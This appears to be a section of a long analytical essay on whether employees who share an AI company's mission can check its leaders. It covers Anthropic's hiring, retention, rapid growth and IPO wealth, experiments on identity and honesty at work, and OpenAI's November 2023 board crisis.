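OpenAI's closest known counterpart is the 2019 agreement that put the Charter ahead of employees' financial stakes. Such an agreement hardly helps an employer choose between applicants, because anyone who wants the job will sign it. An interview can help a little more, because the interviewer can press a candidate who gives a glib answer.

Applicants can also prepare for interviews. Bloomberg found that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Aline Lerner, who founded a firm that sells this help, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if "your salary goes up by $200,000". One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly told Anthropic's interviewer they would not be happy to see the stock reach zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Later applicants can read that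 post and give a different answer at no financial cost, since they don't own any shares yet.

Preparation can quickly weaken the filter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of otherwise qualified applicants would put the mission before money, and that all of them pass the interview. If half of the others also pass, 75% of those who pass would put the mission first. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 90%, that share falls to about 63%, barely better than the 60% expected from hiring qualified applicants at random.

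Even if interviewers could tell what candidates really thought, they might select for the wrong quality. In the stock question, Anthropic's leaders have decided to stop for the sake of safety, and the candidate only has to accept their decision. The immune-system argument depends on employees who will object when the leaders decide to carry on. A candidate who trusts the founders completely could answer the stock question very well and still not object. The question about a moral quandary is a better way to find people who would, especially if the candidate's quandary involved a boss.

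Amodei also told investors that he doesn't want people who "don't work well with others". Most employers would agree, but a person who keeps raising an unwelcome concern can easily get that reputation. Existing employees also conduct the interviews, and they may prefer candidates who understand the mission as they do. Some of the people they hire will then share the belief, which a former employee described to The Washington Post, that gaining power is the responsible thing for Anthropic to do.

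Besley and Ghatak predicted that matching workers to missions would make an organisation more conservative and harder to change. This could help the public. If Anthropic's leaders abandoned its social aims, employees who had joined for those aims would lose motivation, which would hurt the company even if nobody organised a protest. Besley and Ghatak saw the risk of such "mission drift" as a reason to have trustees who safeguard the mission and a leader who is dedicated to it. But the same conservatism would make it harder to correct a mistaken reading of the mission that everyone inside the company shared.

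### What retention figures can show

In May 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published the most widely quoted figures on staff retention at AI companies. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way.

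Amodei attributes this loyalty to the mission. When Meta was making enormous offers to AI researchers in 2025, he refused to match them and said Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", by which he meant alignment with the mission. He said some of his employees wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Turning down a large offer is better evidence of commitment than an interview answer because the employee gives up money. However, employees whose Anthropic shares were rising quickly in value gave up less than it seemed.

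SignalFire worked mainly from LinkedIn profiles. *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？*, a Chinese-language summary of Business Insider's reporting, lists several reasons besides safety for engineers to leave OpenAI for Anthropic. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion at the time and OpenAI at $300 billion, so engineers may have expected Anthropic's shares to gain value faster. Developers also liked Claude and wanted to work on it. In Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls such preferences "cyclic" and says they follow whichever company has the best model.

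The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is especially weak evidence that a mission keeps staff, since DeepMind belongs to an ordinary listed company. The gap with OpenAI is larger, at 13 points, but OpenAI also has a mission to benefit humanity. If missions keep people, something else about OpenAI was offsetting that effect. SignalFire's figures also cover only people who had joined by early 2023, a small fraction of Anthropic's current staff.

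### How worried staff move between companies

Some people, including Anthropic's founders, left OpenAI because they took its mission seriously. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight more people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. Of the ten people, apart from administrative and communications staff, who had contributed to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for safety research, only three remained at the company. OpenAI closed the team that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led, which was responsible for controlling future, more powerful systems. Leike joined Anthropic and, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), now leads its work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people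 intend.

Two of OpenAI's other founders, John Schulman and Durk Kingma, also went to Anthropic. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate more on alignment, though he soon left Anthropic for another start-up. Moves like these change which companies employ the industry's worried researchers, but not how many there are.

If two companies each have 1,000 employees, 300 of them worried about safety, and 200 of the worried people move from the first to the second, the first is left with 100 worried employees out of 800 (12.5%) and the second has 500 out of 1,200 (about 42%). If stopping a dangerous launch takes at least 200 determined people, staff could have stopped one at either company before the move, but only at the second afterwards. The public is exposed to both companies' products, so having more employees worried about safety at Anthropic doesn't make up for having fewer at OpenAI.

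The same movement can do good in other circumstances. If it takes 400 people to stop a launch, neither company had enough worried staff before the move, and gathering at one of them gives those staff influence there. Anthropic also publishes much of its safety research, which OpenAI can use. And a company may treat its safety researchers better if it knows a rival would hire them, but only if its leaders want to keep them.

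Moving may well be the right choice for an individual researcher, since she can do more at a company that gives her the time and computers she needs. But it is a problem for the immune-system argument, because people are most likely to leave the company where objectors are most needed. It also complicates the comparison between the two companies, because Anthropic's stronger safety reputation could be partly a result of hiring OpenAI's most worried staff. In that case, Anthropic's mission attracted people who were already worried and did not cause their concern.

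### The arithmetic of dilution

Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and it told investors in November that it had about 5,300 by the end of September. At least roughly 2,800 of the 5,300, or 53%, had therefore joined since February.

Suppose that 90% of the earlier group put the mission before money and that 60% of the newer group do. These shares are invented, since nobody has measured them. The company then has

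*(0.9 × 2,500 + 0.6 × 2,800) / 5,300 = 3,930 / 5,300 ≈ 74%*

A fall in the share of believers from 90% to 74% in eight months would be fast, but it wouldn't require anyone to change their mind. The number of believers would still have risen, from 2,250 to 3,930.

The effect on a small group is larger than the averages suggest. If five people chosen at random make a launch decision, the chance that all five put the mission first falls from 59% to about 22%, but the chance that at least one does so stays above 99%. Growth of this kind would therefore leave someone in almost every such group who could notice a problem, but she would be less confident that her colleagues would support her.

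The February figure may be imprecise, because Fortune still put the headcount at more than 2,500 in November, after the prospectus had put it at 5,300. The longer trend is better supported. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to prospectus figures that Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. At least 82% of the 5,300 have joined since then. If the 90% applied only to those 940 and the 60% to everyone who joined later, the overall figure would be about 65%.

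The real proportions could be higher or lower. Anthropic has become famous for its safety work, so it may attract more committed applicants than it did as an obscure start-up, and its managers can now choose from far more of them. But it also attracts people who simply want to work at a very successful company.

The mix of jobs has also changed. The technical share of Anthropic's workforce fell from 61% to 56% in a year, as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero* reported that Anthropic's more than 600 vacancies in autumn 2026 included about 120 in sales and 50 in safety. A salesperson can care about humanity as much as a researcher, but is less likely to see a worrying test result and probably earns more when the company launches a product.

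Human staff also do a shrinking share of the work. By August 2026, AI agents directed by employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research, according to Anthropic figures reported by Financial Express. Even if every employee believes in the mission, each has much more work to oversee than in 2024.

### What sudden wealth does to an objector

At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings varied widely. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees had more than $1 million and about 600 had more than $100 million. Using a somewhat lower valuation, the research firm Sacra estimated that about 2,800 current and former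 employees could have at least $1 million in vested shares, which employees keep if they leave.

An employee's wealth depends more on when she joined than on her rank. Weinberg reported that options on $1 million of stock granted in 2024 would be worth about $66 million on average once they vested. An early administrator may therefore be richer than a director who arrived in 2026.

Wealth could make employees more willing to object. Someone with $10 million can resign, pay a lawyer and live comfortably without another job, so threatening to fire her gives a manager little power over her. On this view, Anthropic's early staff are unusually free to object, and they are also the people most likely to have joined for the mission.

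But most of their wealth is still in Anthropic shares. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's next results. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Anthropic adopted these rules to reduce insider trading so that its executives could speak more openly to staff, which should help employees notice problems. The rules also prevent an employee who learns of a dangerous plan from quickly selling her shares before she objects. If her objection delays a major model and the share price falls by a fifth, someone with the average holding loses almost $9 million on paper, and all staff together lose about $46 billion.

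Giving the money away doesn't entirely remove the conflict. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reported that Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares, adding three shares for every one pledged by people hired before 17 May 2024 and one for every one pledged by people hired later. An employee who plans to fund malaria prevention with her shares has an unselfish reason to want the price to stay high. She might find it harder to give up that money for the mission than money she would have spent on herself.

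There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few employees had left Anthropic and that they understood what they would lose by going, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. This suggests that shares keep people at the company, but Benson runs a market in such shares, and he was describing the period before the listing, when staff had few chances to sell. People who stay may also be the ones who object from within. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity in 2024 to be free to criticise the company, but his case doesn't show how many others kept quiet to protect their shares.

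Wealth may affect Anthropic's longer-serving and newer staff differently. Those who joined before 2025 have the most money and can most easily afford to leave. If many of them retire or start charities, newer recruits will replace them, and the proportion of believers in the mission may fall further. Newer recruits have more of their shares still to vest, so they have more to lose by resigning or displeasing a manager.

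## Experiments and surveys on whether stated purpose changes conduct

Even if a company recruits and keeps people who share its mission, their beliefs protect the public only if those beliefs change what they do. Researchers have tested whether a stated purpose has this effect on students, bankers, online pieceworkers and the employees of large companies. The studies measure working harder, behaving honestly and refusing a harmful order, which people often treat as one kind of conduct. An engineer who believes in her company's mission could work every weekend, report all her results truthfully and still build a dangerous product because her manager asked her to. The immune-system argument depends mostly on refusal, on which these studies offer the least evidence.

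### What it costs to act against one's identity

Economists usually describe a person as weighing up money, leisure and similar goods. *Economics and Identity* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2000) adds her sense of who she is to that list. She belongs to social categories, such as soldier or banker, and has ideas about how people in those categories should behave. If she acts against those ideas, she feels worse, even if nobody else finds out.

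Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, applied this to employers, beginning with the first day at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. New cadets strip to their underwear, have their hair cut off and put on a uniform. Each then has to salute an older cadet and repeat a set sentence until he gets it exactly right. The academy is trying to change how the cadets see themselves. A cadet who comes to think of himself as an army officer will "lose utility", in the economists' phrase, whenever he falls short of what he thinks an officer should be. Akerlof and Kranton considered this the ideal way to motivate people whose effort is hard to observe or reward. Safety testers at an AI company are in that position, because a manager can't easily tell whether a tester who reports nothing dangerous searched for a month or barely looked.

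But an employee can hold several ideals at once, and they may conflict. Suppose she would feel 6 units of discomfort if she went along with a harmful plan, because it betrays the mission, and would lose 4 units in pay and prospects if she objected. She objects. Now suppose she also thinks a good employee stands by her colleagues, so objecting would add 3 units of discomfort. Objecting now totals 7 units, more than the 6 for going along, so she keeps quiet, although she believes in the mission as much as before.

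The company might try to help by making her identify with it more strongly. If that doubled both kinds of discomfort, the downside of silence would be 12 units and that of objecting 10, so she would object after all. But if the discomfort of disloyalty had started at 7 units, doubling both would widen the gap in favour of silence. The numbers are invented, but the theory predicts that stronger identification can lead to more objections or fewer, depending on what employees think a good member of the company does.

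Akerlof and Kranton argued that supervisors give an employer information but can also divide the workforce and weaken workers' own motivation. In a later paper, they added that unmonitored workers are less hostile to the firm, but may come to identify with their own work group and adopt norms that restrict output. A factory owner would normally regret such norms, but the public might welcome them at an AI company if, for example, members of a safety team privately agreed never to approve a model in a hurry.

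### Students who stuffed envelopes for the wrong candidate

People usually choose their employers, so it is hard to measure how much harder they work for a mission they believe in. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, solved this by assigning people to missions at random. They used the 2012 US presidential election because both campaigns had spent millions of dollars publicizing their aims, and because some participants would end up working for a side they opposed. A cancer charity has almost no opponents, so it would not have allowed this comparison.

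Weeks before the experiment, they surveyed students at their college about politics. Then 207 of them came to a laboratory, where each had 15 minutes to address and stuff letters for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. The letters were for independent voters in Ohio. Everyone received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar for each finished letter. The average numbers of letters were:

| | $20 only | $20 plus a bonus per letter |
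|---|---|---|
| Working for the candidate they preferred | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Working for the other candidate | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Across both pay schemes, students working for their own side produced 72% more than those working for the other. This gap reflected both enthusiasm and reluctance, which Carpenter and Gong separated by comparing each group with fairly indifferent students, those who had declined in the earlier survey to give either campaign any of a possible $100. Students on their own side produced 27% more than the indifferent students, and students on the wrong side produced 43% less. This comparison is less secure than the main one because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how much students cared about politics. But the 27% increase is in line with the increases of 10% to 32% found in earlier experiments in which people's work earned money for a charity.

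These findings are fairly good evidence that a mission can increase effort, but effort is all they cover. Harder work serves the public only if the work itself does, and staff who are enthusiastic about building AI will build it faster whether or not that benefits the public.

In the same experiment, some students came close to refusing. About a third of those assigned to the candidate they opposed produced no letters at all, compared with only one of the 104 working for their own side. Students working for the opposing candidate also produced about 5% fewer letters for every extra $10 they had been willing to give to their preferred campaign. Among students working for their own side, stronger feelings made no difference to output. This gives some support to the immune-system argument, since conviction had its clearest effect on people who were asked to work against it.

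The students who refused gave up little, because they kept the $20 whether they worked or not and had no career at the campaign to lose. When Carpenter and Gong offered a bonus of a dollar a letter, the share of mismatched students who produced nothing fell from 41% to about 26%, although this drop could have been due to chance. Their output rose by 86%, which was well beyond chance. The average mismatched student earned less than $12 in bonuses, yet the bonuses recovered more than two-thirds of the output lost to the mismatch.

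The students also knew when they were working for the other side, because Carpenter and Gong told them whose letters they were stuffing. "Benefit humanity" is more like a cancer charity's mission than a political campaign's. Almost nobody at OpenAI opposes it, so an employee has to decide for herself that a plan goes against the mission before her belief in it can affect her conduct.

A later experiment, *What drives motivated agents*, tested whether people work harder because the mission is right or because their employer shares it. Participants cared mostly about whether the employer shared it. This fits Besley and Ghatak's concern about mission drift, though leaders could keep staff motivated just by seeming sincere.

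### Bankers and coin tosses

The best-known experiment on professional identity and honesty suggests that a professional identity can make people less honest. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked roughly half about their jobs, such as how long they had worked in banking, and the rest about their leisure. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing which side would win about $20 each time. They could collect their winnings only if they claimed at least as many wins as a participant in an earlier trial.

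Nobody could tell whether a particular banker lied, but an honest group should report wins about half the time. According to figures in University of Chicago Magazine (2015), bankers who had talked about work reported 58.2% wins, compared with 51.6% for those who had talked about leisure, which could easily be luck. If people lied only about tosses they had lost, the work group lied about roughly 16% of those tosses and the leisure group about 3%. On average, bankers in the work group each claimed about $13 more.

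Cohn and colleagues also tested 133 employees from other industries and found that thinking about work didn't make them less honest. They concluded that the bankers were honest people in a business culture that tolerated or favoured dishonesty, and that the questions about work had brought that culture's norms to mind. If they were right, employees follow the norms learned from colleagues, whatever values their employer has published.

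Stöckl's *Dishonest or professional behavior?* (2015) argued that the bankers might instead have been acting as their profession requires. Thinking about banking also doesn't seem to make bankers worse in every way. In another experiment, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal found that bankers reminded of their profession took significantly less risk with an investment, although many people blame banking culture for reckless risk-taking.

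Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the coin test on 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Reminding them of work had no significant effect in either place. In the larger sample, bankers with and without the reminder claimed almost the same number of wins, slightly more than a fair coin would give, so some people were lying. Among those who hadn't heard of such research, bankers reminded of work reported an average of 5.3 wins in ten tosses, and the others 5.2.

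The Middle Eastern result is harder to interpret because the reminder may not have worked. As a check, Rahwan and colleagues had asked participants to complete word fragments, expecting people with banking on their minds to form more banking words. Of the 71 bankers reminded of work, 47 completed a fragment ending in "ock" as "clock" and only two as "stock". The researchers chose different words for the Asia-Pacific sample, where the reminded bankers formed significantly more banking words. That sample was also nearly five times as large as the original, so its result deserves more weight.

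Both teams may be right about the bankers they tested. Rahwan and her colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two agreed to take part, both commercial banks (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, 2019). Banks that expected an embarrassing result probably declined. Cohn and his colleagues replied that the bank in their own study had been involved in several legal disputes over "problematic business practices" (Ritter, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, 2019). This is slightly at odds with their 2014 claim that 80 employees of other banks had behaved similarly, though 80 people are too few to reveal a moderate difference.

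The replication gives good reason to doubt that banking in general makes people dishonest. It leaves open whether the culture of a particular troubled company can do so, which matters more for AI. Researchers running the test at AI companies would face the same obstacle as Rahwan's team, because the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to take part.

Rahwan and colleagues also told some of the Asia-Pacific bankers that their winnings would go to a charity linked to the bank. These bankers claimed about as many wins as those who could keep the money. If people will lie as readily for a good cause as for themselves, it isn't enough for a company with a mission to hire staff who care about good causes.

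### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

In an experiment by List and Momeni, an employer's good deeds led more workers to shirk. If moral licensing explains this result, employees who believe they are helping to save humanity may feel entitled to many lapses in conduct.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, pointed out that the effect in List and Momeni's working paper was statistically significant only when the employer's message promised a donation to UNICEF, the children's charity, "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Without the quoted phrase, the main results weren't significant. Burbano and Chiles argued that few real companies describe their good works that way.

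They also ran their own experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace for small jobs that List and Momeni had used. They hired people to make market research calls and report what happened, with a bonus for each completed survey. The workers had every reason to think nobody could check their reports, but Burbano and Chiles owned all the phone numbers and could compare each report with the calls that came in.

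Workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls, out of five, than workers who hadn't. Signing an honour code, a pledge to behave honestly, reduced misreported calls by a similar amount, 0.54, and combining the two added little. Neither made workers less likely to claim bonuses they hadn't earned. Reading about the employer's social responsibility seems to have discouraged lies that saved a little effort, but not lies that brought in extra money.

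In a separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, Burbano and Chiles found a likely reason for the improvement. People said they would feel worse about lying to an employer if they believed it really was doing good. This supports the idea that people avoid behaving badly partly because of how it would make them feel, and suggests that a mission loses its effect on employees who come to see it as public relations.

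These experiments give no strong reason to expect that a mission makes staff misbehave. List and Momeni's finding is fragile, and Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in the same marketplace. But the wording that increased misbehavior gave workers personal credit for the employer's good deed, and AI companies do this much more than most. Anthropic presents the job itself as the good deed and tells its staff that none of them are bystanders, whereas a firm that gives 1% of its profits to a school keeps the good deed separate from the job.

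Burbano and Chiles found evidence on both sides of this point. In their survey, people who felt they were personally doing good were less likely to say they would misreport. In their experiment, people who volunteered for charities misreported more. The experiment measured actual behaviour, which is usually better evidence than what people say they would do, but it relied on workers' own accounts of their volunteering, and volunteers may differ from other people in many ways.

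In both experiments, workers harmed their employer by wasting its money or lying to it, and the good deeds either increased or reduced this misconduct. The immune-system argument is about harm to people outside the company, and an employee can be scrupulously honest with her employer while helping it mislead them.

### Wrongdoing for the company's sake

In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) asked employees how far they agreed that, to help their organisation, they would do things such as misrepresent the truth to make it look good or exaggerate the quality of its products to customers. They also measured how strongly the employees identified with their employer and believed in returning favours.

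In two surveys, people who identified strongly with their employer were more willing to act unethically for its benefit, such as by lying, if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The surveys did not show that identification alone was enough. Umphress and her colleagues suggested that these employees may see lying for the company as a way of repaying it.

This survey evidence is less direct than the coin tosses, because people reported what they would be willing to do. Some may have been unusually frank and others may have been flattering themselves. A survey taken at a single point in time also can't establish that identification causes the willingness. An employee who has already slightly distorted the truth for her company may identify with it more afterwards, to feel better about what she did.

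Even so, the finding is a serious problem for the immune-system argument, according to which employees who identify with their organization are harder to recruit into wrongdoing. An AI company with a strong mission is likely to have many such employees. Those whom it has also treated well, by giving them shares that made them rich and matching their gifts to charity, have good reason to feel indebted to it. If a safety test produced an alarming but ambiguous result just before a regulator's visit, an employee who would never falsify an expense claim might call it "inconclusive" to protect a company she believes the world needs.

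In Akerlof and Kranton's theory, her identity is motivating her as it should, and the trouble comes from her ideal of a good employee. If she thought that people at her company told the truth even when it hurt the company, the same feeling of belonging would push her to report the result in full. If the mission states only whom the company wants to benefit, she has to choose between these ideals herself, and she will probably base her choice on what happened to the last person who brought bad news.

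### Advertised values and the ones employees recognise

Experiments show how a message affects people for a few minutes or hours. To learn whether purpose matters over years, researchers have compared companies.

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), the economists Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales studied the values that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, advertise. They found that 85% had a section on their websites about corporate culture, and around 70% mentioned integrity or respect. They found no connection between these advertised values and how well a company performed. But companies did perform better if their employees said in surveys that managers were honest and that their actions matched their words.

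Unsurprisingly, the researchers learned little from the advertisements, since they couldn't tell large companies apart by a value that most of them claim. An employee who has watched her managers for years knows more than anyone could learn from a website. But the survey answers could partly reflect the company's success, because people tend to admire the managers of a company that is doing well.

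Guiso and his colleagues also found that publicly traded companies were less able to sustain integrity as a value than privately owned ones. Anthropic became publicly traded in November 2026. Public and private companies differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that selling shares will change Anthropic, but it is a reason to watch what its employees say about their managers over the next few years.

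*Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) used survey answers from about 500,000 employees to estimate how much meaning people found in their work at each of several hundred American companies. This measure of purpose was unrelated to financial performance by itself, but it predicted better results at companies where employees also said that management was clear about where the company was going and how it would get there. The connection depended on the sense of purpose among middle managers and professional staff, not among senior executives.

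This would be welcome news for Dario Amodei, who spends much of his time explaining Anthropic's direction to such people. It is less useful to the public because the study measured profit. A company probably gets more done when its employees share a purpose and know the plan, whether or not the plan is good. Like the envelope experiment, the study is about effort and doesn't show outsiders whether the staff would stop.

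Research on codes of conduct comes closer to measuring harm. A code is usually longer and more specific than a mission statement, and may forbid bribes or tell employees how to report a concern. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether codes work. About 35% of them found codes effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, 14% had mixed results, and one study found that a code could do harm.

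Kaptein and Schwartz attributed much of the disagreement to the studies' different definitions of a code, measures of success and methods. Counting studies in this way also gives a small, careless survey the same weight as a careful one. Still, the count makes it hard to believe that publishing good principles reliably improves behaviour, and most codes at least tell employees what they mustn't do, while a mission is vaguer. A mission may make up for some of that vagueness by shaping how employees see themselves more than a code does, since few people see rules on accepting gifts as part of who they are. But none of these company-level studies compared missions with codes.

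### From bankers and pieceworkers to AI researchers

A mission could matter more to AI researchers than to the people in these experiments. An online pieceworker may work for a stranger for an hour and never think of the employer again. A researcher who joined Anthropic because she fears AI has built her career, friendships and view of herself around that fear. If a paragraph about an employer's good works can change how pieceworkers report phone calls, years of belief could well have a larger effect on her. Loyalty could also have a larger effect on her, for the same reasons.

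A banker in the original coin test could gain at most $200, while an Anthropic employee with an average shareholding would lose about 44,000 times as much on paper if her objection lowered the share price by a fifth. Rahwan and colleagues cited evidence that the size of a reward hardly affects how much people lie, and some evidence that higher stakes make them more honest. This is mildly reassuring about honesty, but the rewards in such experiments are small compared with a fortune in shares, and lying about a coin differs from giving up a fortune to stop a colleague's project.

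A banker who reported her coin tosses honestly also disappointed nobody. An employee who refuses an order has to contradict her manager, usually in front of people she likes, and may delay work they have spent months on. The coin test includes none of this social pressure, and the students who stuffed no envelopes faced very little of it. Results on private honesty are therefore a poor guide to how many people would refuse an order, because someone who would not cheat for $20 may still be unable to say no in a meeting.

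The right answer was also obvious in most of the experiments. A participant knew which side of the coin had come up, and a caller knew whether she had made the call. These experiments' results therefore apply best to clear cases at an AI company, such as an instruction to delete a test result, and much less well to disputed ones, such as a launch that half the safety team thinks is acceptable.

Researchers could test this more closely by hiring people for a real job and telling half of them, chosen at random, about the employer's mission to protect the public. Later a manager would ask everyone to do something that seemed likely to harm outsiders, such as removing a warning from a product manual. Some people would lose a large bonus if they refused, and others would lose nothing. The researchers would count the refusals in each group and make sure that no altered manual reached a customer.

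Researchers should also ask people to explain their decisions, because the mission might lead some to refuse because the employer exists to protect the public, and others to comply because they assume such an employer must have a good reason. If the mission increased refusals among people with nothing to lose but not among those with a bonus at stake, it would have changed conduct only when refusing required no personal sacrifice.

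## How OpenAI's board and staff both invoked the mission in November 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all of the company's employees defied the board, with far more at stake than anyone had in the experiments, and within five days staff and investors forced it to take him back. The immune-system argument assumes that staff can see harmful plans and act together against them, and that leaders must yield to the staff or institutions that object. The episode tests both premises, but the staff were objecting to the institution, and both sides said they were protecting the mission.

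### A board that answered only to the mission

OpenAI ran its business through a for-profit company, OpenAI LLC. Microsoft owned 49% of it and had committed up to $13 billion, but the directors of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company and chose their own successors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call such directors mission guardians because they can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' returns.

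Directors of an ordinary company have to look after its shareholders, but OpenAI's directors appear to have had no duty except to carry out the non-profit's mission, even if that reduced profits. The company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and its independent directors could not hold any financial interest in the business. Time reported that Altman had helped design this structure. On paper, it gave the mission strong protection, because the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone who stood to lose money.

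The board had six members on the morning of 17 November. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, did not.

### From the dismissal to the return

At noon that Friday, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he had lost his job and his board seat. The directors announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave the staff no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest, and three senior researchers also quit that day, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

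The directors did have examples, in a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at the independent directors' request. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, he sent it only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. The secrecy probably helped the directors act, but it also meant that the staff learned of the dismissal without any of the evidence for it.

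Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice of Altman's removal. It said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI, while privately pressing the board to reinstate him, as other investors were doing. OpenAI's executives also pressed the board, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something like this to the executives, probably more directly.

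On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it with colleagues to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday the staff sent the board a letter, which DailyAI printed in full. They wrote that the directors' handling of the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company", and that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI, unless all the current directors resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The letter had more than 500 signatures in early reports.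 By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The directors gave way on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, whom the staff had suggested in their letter, became chair, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the changes as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Taylor (2023), in his first statement as chair, promised to improve the board's procedures to match the importance of OpenAI's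 mission.

### Whether destroying OpenAI could have served its mission

The staff quoted the board's remark that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" as evidence that the directors were unfit. But the remark was correct as a claim about the mission. OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival in some circumstances, so the company can't hold that its survival always serves the mission.

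In his deposition, Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'". So he and Toner could agree on what the mission meant but disagree about what would happen if the company collapsed.

OpenAI's collapse might have made AI development safer if the staff had scattered or a more careful company had taken over their work. OpenAI's directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited at first, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. He also recalled that the other directors were much keener than he was and that Toner had suggested the idea, an account she publicly disputed, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

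Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat to leave changed which decision would better serve the mission. If OpenAI collapsed, many of the same people would probably do the same work under Altman at Microsoft, which no non-profit controlled. A director who cared only about the mission then had a good reason to take him back, even if she still thought he deserved to go. The directors' decision to reinstate him is therefore poor evidence that they had been wrong to dismiss him, or that they had put money first.

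### Defending the mission against a silent board

The staff may have signed the letter because they thought the directors were endangering the mission. If so, we would expect them to complain about how the board had acted and ask for better directors, without trying to end the non-profit's control. They did both in the letter. We would also expect them to be willing to reconsider if the directors produced good evidence, but the directors never did, so this was not tested.

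Two things fit this explanation less well. The staff demanded Altman's return without first asking for an investigation into whether he had misled the board. They also threatened to move to Microsoft, an ordinary listed company where someone devoted to OpenAI's mission should have been reluctant to work. But they may never have expected to go, and threatening to leave can be a sensible way to bargain even for someone who would hate to do it.

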